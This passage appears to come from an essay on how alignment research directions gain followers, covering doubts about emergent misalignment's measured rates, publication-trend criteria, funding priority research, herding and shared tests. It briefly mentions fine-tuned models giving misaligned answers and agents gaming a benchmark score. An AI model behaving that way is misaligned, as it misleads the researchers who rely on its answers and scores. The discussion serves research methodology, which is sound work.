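Some readers doubt how strong the effect is. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the forum version of Turner and colleagues' paper, pointed out that the 20% rate came from questions the original team had selected. On questions fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%, about the same as the 5.2% for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a rerun on a small model and questions the instructions researchers had been giving GPT-4o for grading answers. Because the original test was easy to reuse, any fault in it would have spread to the follow-up studies.

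The alignment researcher could copy several features of this case. She could release her forty maze agents with code that runs on a laptop, include the comparisons that rule out dull explanations, and choose one example that people can understand in a sentence. She can't plan a surprise, but she can look where one is likely, such as among the pairs of agents for which her definition gives a different answer from the simpler method of picking the more confident agent. If an agent that hesitates at every turn adapts better when the walls move, and only her definition predicted this, people may want to know why. A patient team could also reproduce some of Betley's luck by asking every newly trained model the same unrelated questions a hundred times each, which would almost never miss an answer that occurs 5% of the time.

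The emergent misalignment result suited other people's skills, which would be harder to copy. The groups that followed up already trained and examined language models, so they could start without learning anything new. Emergent misalignment was also unknown before 2025, whereas most of the researcher's colleagues have heard her idea and doubt it, so a surprising result might not change their minds as easily.

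### Spotting a wave in the publication record

If topics gave some early sign before they became popular, funders and researchers could look for it. Khanbayov and Kurban, who had 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025, propose four criteria for such a sign:

- The topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its paper count grew at least two and a half times in one of the last two years.
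- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They applied these criteria to 223 topics as of 2022, then checked which ones at least tripled their yearly count by 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple | Share that tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 19 | 52 | 27% |
| Did not | 11 | 141 | 7% |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 13.5% |

Of the 30 topics that tripled, 19 met the criteria, so the criteria are somewhat informative. But nearly three quarters of the topics that met them did not triple. Interpretability grew more than fourfold but did not meet the criteria because it was too old to count as recent.

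The test is also weaker than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the criteria after studying five topics that had already taken off, including large language models, which surged during the test period. The conferences also accepted about 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its count by increasing its share of papers by only about a third.

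Even a perfect version couldn't identify a direction before many researchers start moving into it, because growing numbers of papers at several large conferences mean that they already have. Agent foundations had about ten listed outputs in 2025, and forum posts don't appear in conference records. Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers to choose topics that meet the criteria, which might suit someone's career but would make neglected topics more neglected. A funder could instead assume that a topic meeting all four criteria will probably attract people without the funder's help.

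Publication records might be more useful for showing when researchers should leave a direction than when they should enter one. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* describes research bubbles, in which papers on a subject are cited mostly by people close to the original work. Funders kept giving grants to such subfields after the subfields had collapsed. Agent foundations would also look narrow by this measure just because it is small, so a funder would have to compare it with other subjects of the same size.

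### Paying people to decide what matters

In 2026 an alignment researcher proposed the more direct approach of paying people to work out which problems the field most needs to solve. Researchers now mostly do this in their spare time or while applying for grants, when they have a reason to make their own plans sound good. Staff at funders and AI companies also do it, but publish little of their reasoning. The people paid to do this work would mainly predict how developers will build and use very powerful AI, then use those predictions to decide which research would help.

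The proposer guessed that such work receives about 0.1% of alignment funding. For a funder that spends $1 billion a year, that share would be $1 million, and the work would pay for itself if it made the rest of the money 0.1% more useful. Nobody has shown that it would, and the proposer has a conflict of interest because they already do this kind of research.

John Wentworth objected that thinking about priorities is one of the most common ways to avoid a hard problem. He argued that people who can't make progress on alignment itself turn to planning because it feels easier, and that it feels easier only because it is so far from anything that could prove them wrong. This extends his streetlighting complaint to strategy. The proposer replied that researchers now more often avoid hard problems by running experiments, and that good work on priorities would identify the hard parts and make them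 more difficult to avoid.

They disagreed less than this suggests. Wentworth thought it reasonable to pay people who already understand the hard parts to explain them, but he wouldn't hire recent graduates of training programmes to do it. Other readers doubted that anyone can tell which agenda is right without trying it. That objection is strongest when trials are quick. If a trial would take three years, as some work in agent foundations might, even a rough judgment beforehand could save a lot of time.

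Another participant had applied for a grant to map the disagreements behind each agenda. Two projects may both be described as work on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction) but depend on quite different assumptions. The map would let a funder see which disputed question each project addresses. An entry might record that the alignment researcher's definition matters only if trained models contain something like a goal that researchers could find by looking inside them, then list who doubts this and what result would change their minds. The map would be useful to newcomers even if it never ranked the agendas, and people who disagreed with an entry could correct it. But researchers might come to treat a list of today's disagreements as complete and overlook an idea that doesn't fit any of them.

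### Choosing a signal

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a small surprising result can attract researchers quickly, but it is one success, and nobody has counted the surprising results that everyone ignored. Surprising results are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose only 2% of such effects are real, and an experiment reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. Even if the experiment never misses a real effect, a positive result has only a 29% chance of being correct. A researcher should therefore try to get someone else to repeat her result before she promotes it.

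A precise problem statement lasts longer. The 2016 list still describes faults that researchers study, and the contest on eliciting latent knowledge drew 197 proposals. But precision isn't enough by itself. Nelson's question about colouring the plane was precise and still went decades without progress. A precise version of a vague problem can also leave out the part that made the problem important.

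A shared test lets people who disagree about an idea agree on whether it worked. Automated researchers could reduce ten alignment failures largely because each had a score. But people and AI agents then try to raise the score, so a fault in the test misleads all of them. If the alignment researcher published her maze test, she should keep some of the test agents private and replace them regularly, so that a definition can't pass just by fitting the published examples.

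Prominent scientists appear to influence which fields others work in. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) summarizes research finding that after star life scientists died early, their collaborators contributed less to the field, outsiders contributed more, and the field often moved in new directions. So an eminent researcher may attract colleagues to a neglected subject and later discourage newcomers from changing it.

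Following such a person can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In his survey, Zollman gives the example of people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the first person has said "red". That person must have drawn at least two reds, so the two draws together are either evenly split or favour red, and you say "red" too. Everyone after you may do the same, and a long row of announcements would then contain little more information than the first. Similarly, if a well-known researcher moved to agent foundations and ten students followed, an onlooker might count eleven independent judgments when there was only one.

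Still, people do need to hear what others believe. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a community choosing between the theory that burning adds oxygen to a material and the older theory that it releases a substance called phlogiston. Half of the simulated scientists observed changes in mass, which favoured oxygen, and half observed only gas. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen. The mass group was right by design, so the simulation can't show how often shared confidence would spread an error instead. A senior researcher who changes direction could reduce that danger by publishing a probability and the evidence behind it, and saying how much of the decision rests on other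 people's opinions.

Published failures are a less obvious way to attract researchers, but they can show that a problem is still open, and they sped up discovery in the chemistry simulations by Rzhetsky and colleagues. However, two weak negative results can end work on a good idea, as in Zollman's example. The alignment researcher can guard against this by reporting how likely her test was to fail even if the definition was sound. For her maze test that chance is one in five, and a reader who knows this might decide the idea deserves another attempt.
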